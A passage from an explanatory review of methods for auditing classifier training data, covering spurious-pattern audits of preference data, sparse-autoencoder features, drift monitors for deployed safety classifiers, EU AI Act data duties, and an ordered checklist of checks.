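Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first half of their audit on RewardBench2, a collection of preferences divided into six subjects. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, responses of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In mathematics, the chosen responses more often offered to help solve the problem step by step (odds ratio 22.7). In the part on safety, apologetic wording was strongly associated with the chosen response (odds ratio 25.5), which may be proper, since a polite refusal is often the right answer to a dangerous request. In the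 part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed, which could mean that the data is clean or that its patterns are hard to express as code. The researchers did not test a reward model, so these results describe only the data.

A language model can instead describe the preferences in ordinary sentences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles from a set of choices and uses AI annotators to evaluate those principles. A reader would spot a bias at once in a principle such as "choose the longer answer". However, like a word count, a principle that fits the choices is only correlated with them.

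Sparse autoencoders look for features inside the model. As *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes the method, an encoder turns the model's internal activity *x*, a list of *d* numbers, into a longer list

f = ReLU(W x + b)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes most entries of *f* zero for any given text, in the hope that each remaining one stands for something a person can recognise. *SAFER* (2025) applies this to about 102,000 preference pairs on safety. It identifies 32 features related to safety, uses them to score how well each pair fits, and cleans the data by discarding the pairs with the lowest scores.

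Such features could capture tone or subject matter that UNMASK's code can't express. But someone has to interpret each feature, and a mistaken interpretation would be hard to notice. Discarding low-scoring pairs carries the same risk as discarding hard examples, because an unusual pair may be the one that corrects the model.

### Monitoring after release

An audit describes the data and model at one point in time, but the texts a classifier receives keep changing. Two studies from June 2026 tested ways of detecting these changes. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on older CivilComments posts and ran several monitors on posts from 2017.

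| Monitor | Change from the older posts | Alarm threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the texts' character patterns | 0.078 | 0.30 | No |
| Classifier's average probability of toxicity | −0.0007 | 0.03 | No |
| Classifier's average uncertainty | +0.007 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of posts that attack an identity group | +0.033 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Toxic posts missed, as a share of all posts | +0.012 | 0.005 | Yes |

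The three monitors that work without human labels did not raise an alarm, although the classifier missed about 12 more toxic posts per 1,000. The two alarms that did go off required annotations that a platform would not have right away. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed human reviews or other indirect signals instead.

The comparison depends on the thresholds, which the researchers chose. With a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.30, the first monitor would also have raised an alarm. The number of missed posts also rises when toxic posts become more common. If a classifier always catches 85% of toxic posts and their share rises from 40% to 50%, the missed posts rise from 6% to 7.5% of the total. The published figures imply that about half of the test posts were toxic, far more than on the real platform, so part of the increase may come from how the researchers assembled the samples.

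Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used only the classifier's scores. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set and finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F(x) recent − F(x) reference|

*F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, *D* is at least 0.3. An alarm sounds when *D* exceeds a level it rarely reaches on ordinary traffic.

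When the prompts switched to paraphrases, the alarm took an average of 28 texts to go off with a DeBERTa classifier and 86 with Google's ShieldGemma. For prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, it took 32 texts with DeBERTa and 94 with Meta's Llama Guard. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have produced different scores. The delays therefore don't measure how quickly the monitor would detect a loss of accuracy.

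When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The monitor had learned what was normal from too narrow a sample, which is the fault it was supposed to detect in classifiers. Leong recommends recalibrating it on representative traffic.

### Legal duties on training data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data. These systems include classifiers that filter job applications or assess students, but generally not spam filters. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Developers must look for biases that could harm health, safety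 or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

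Representative data can still contain spurious features. A random sample of an employer's past applications would be representative of them and would still contain any link between gendered words and earlier hiring decisions. The duty to look for bias could cover this case, but Article 10 is about the data and sets out no test of whether the finished model uses a particular feature.

### An order for the checks

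A developer with a labelled dataset and a trained classifier could combine these methods as follows.

1. Record where each text came from, how the collectors found it and who labelled it, then compare the texts with a sample from the setting where the classifier will run. This can expose a keyword search or a collection made up of short tweets. It misses correlations that exist in both places, such as the one between identity and toxicity on a single platform.

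2. Count words against labels and train a classifier on part of each text. Include a list of names and phrases that would be harmful to get wrong. Rare phrases that nobody listed will escape, and the counts can't distinguish real abuse from a dialect that annotators misread.

3. Ask a language model to propose patterns as code, and keep those that hold on separate examples. This finds combinations of words and differences in length or format, but tone, topic and sarcasm are hard to write as code.

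4. Have people who know the task decide whether each pattern should affect the label. They would probably strike insults off the list. They may disagree about mixed cases, such as enthusiasm in a helpful review.

5. Edit the patterns out one at a time, with at least 100 examples each, and repeat the test on several training runs. Also insert each pattern into texts with the opposite label, and rewrite some texts without removing anything, to measure the effect of rewriting alone. None of this reveals a feature that is missing from the list.

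6. Read the classifier's most confident errors and the training examples with the most influence on them. Input reduction can show which words were enough to trigger a wrong label. New patterns found this way can go back to step 3, but kinds of text that the labelled data lacks will not appear among the errors.

7. Try more than one correction, and compare false alarms and misses for every group on labelled text from a new source. Small groups, such as comments that mention two identities, may have too few examples for a reliable result.

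8. After release, label a random sample of traffic at regular intervals and run automatic monitors in between. Where hateful texts are as rare as in OpenAI's traffic, a random sample of a few thousand measures false alarms well but says little about how much hate the classifier misses.
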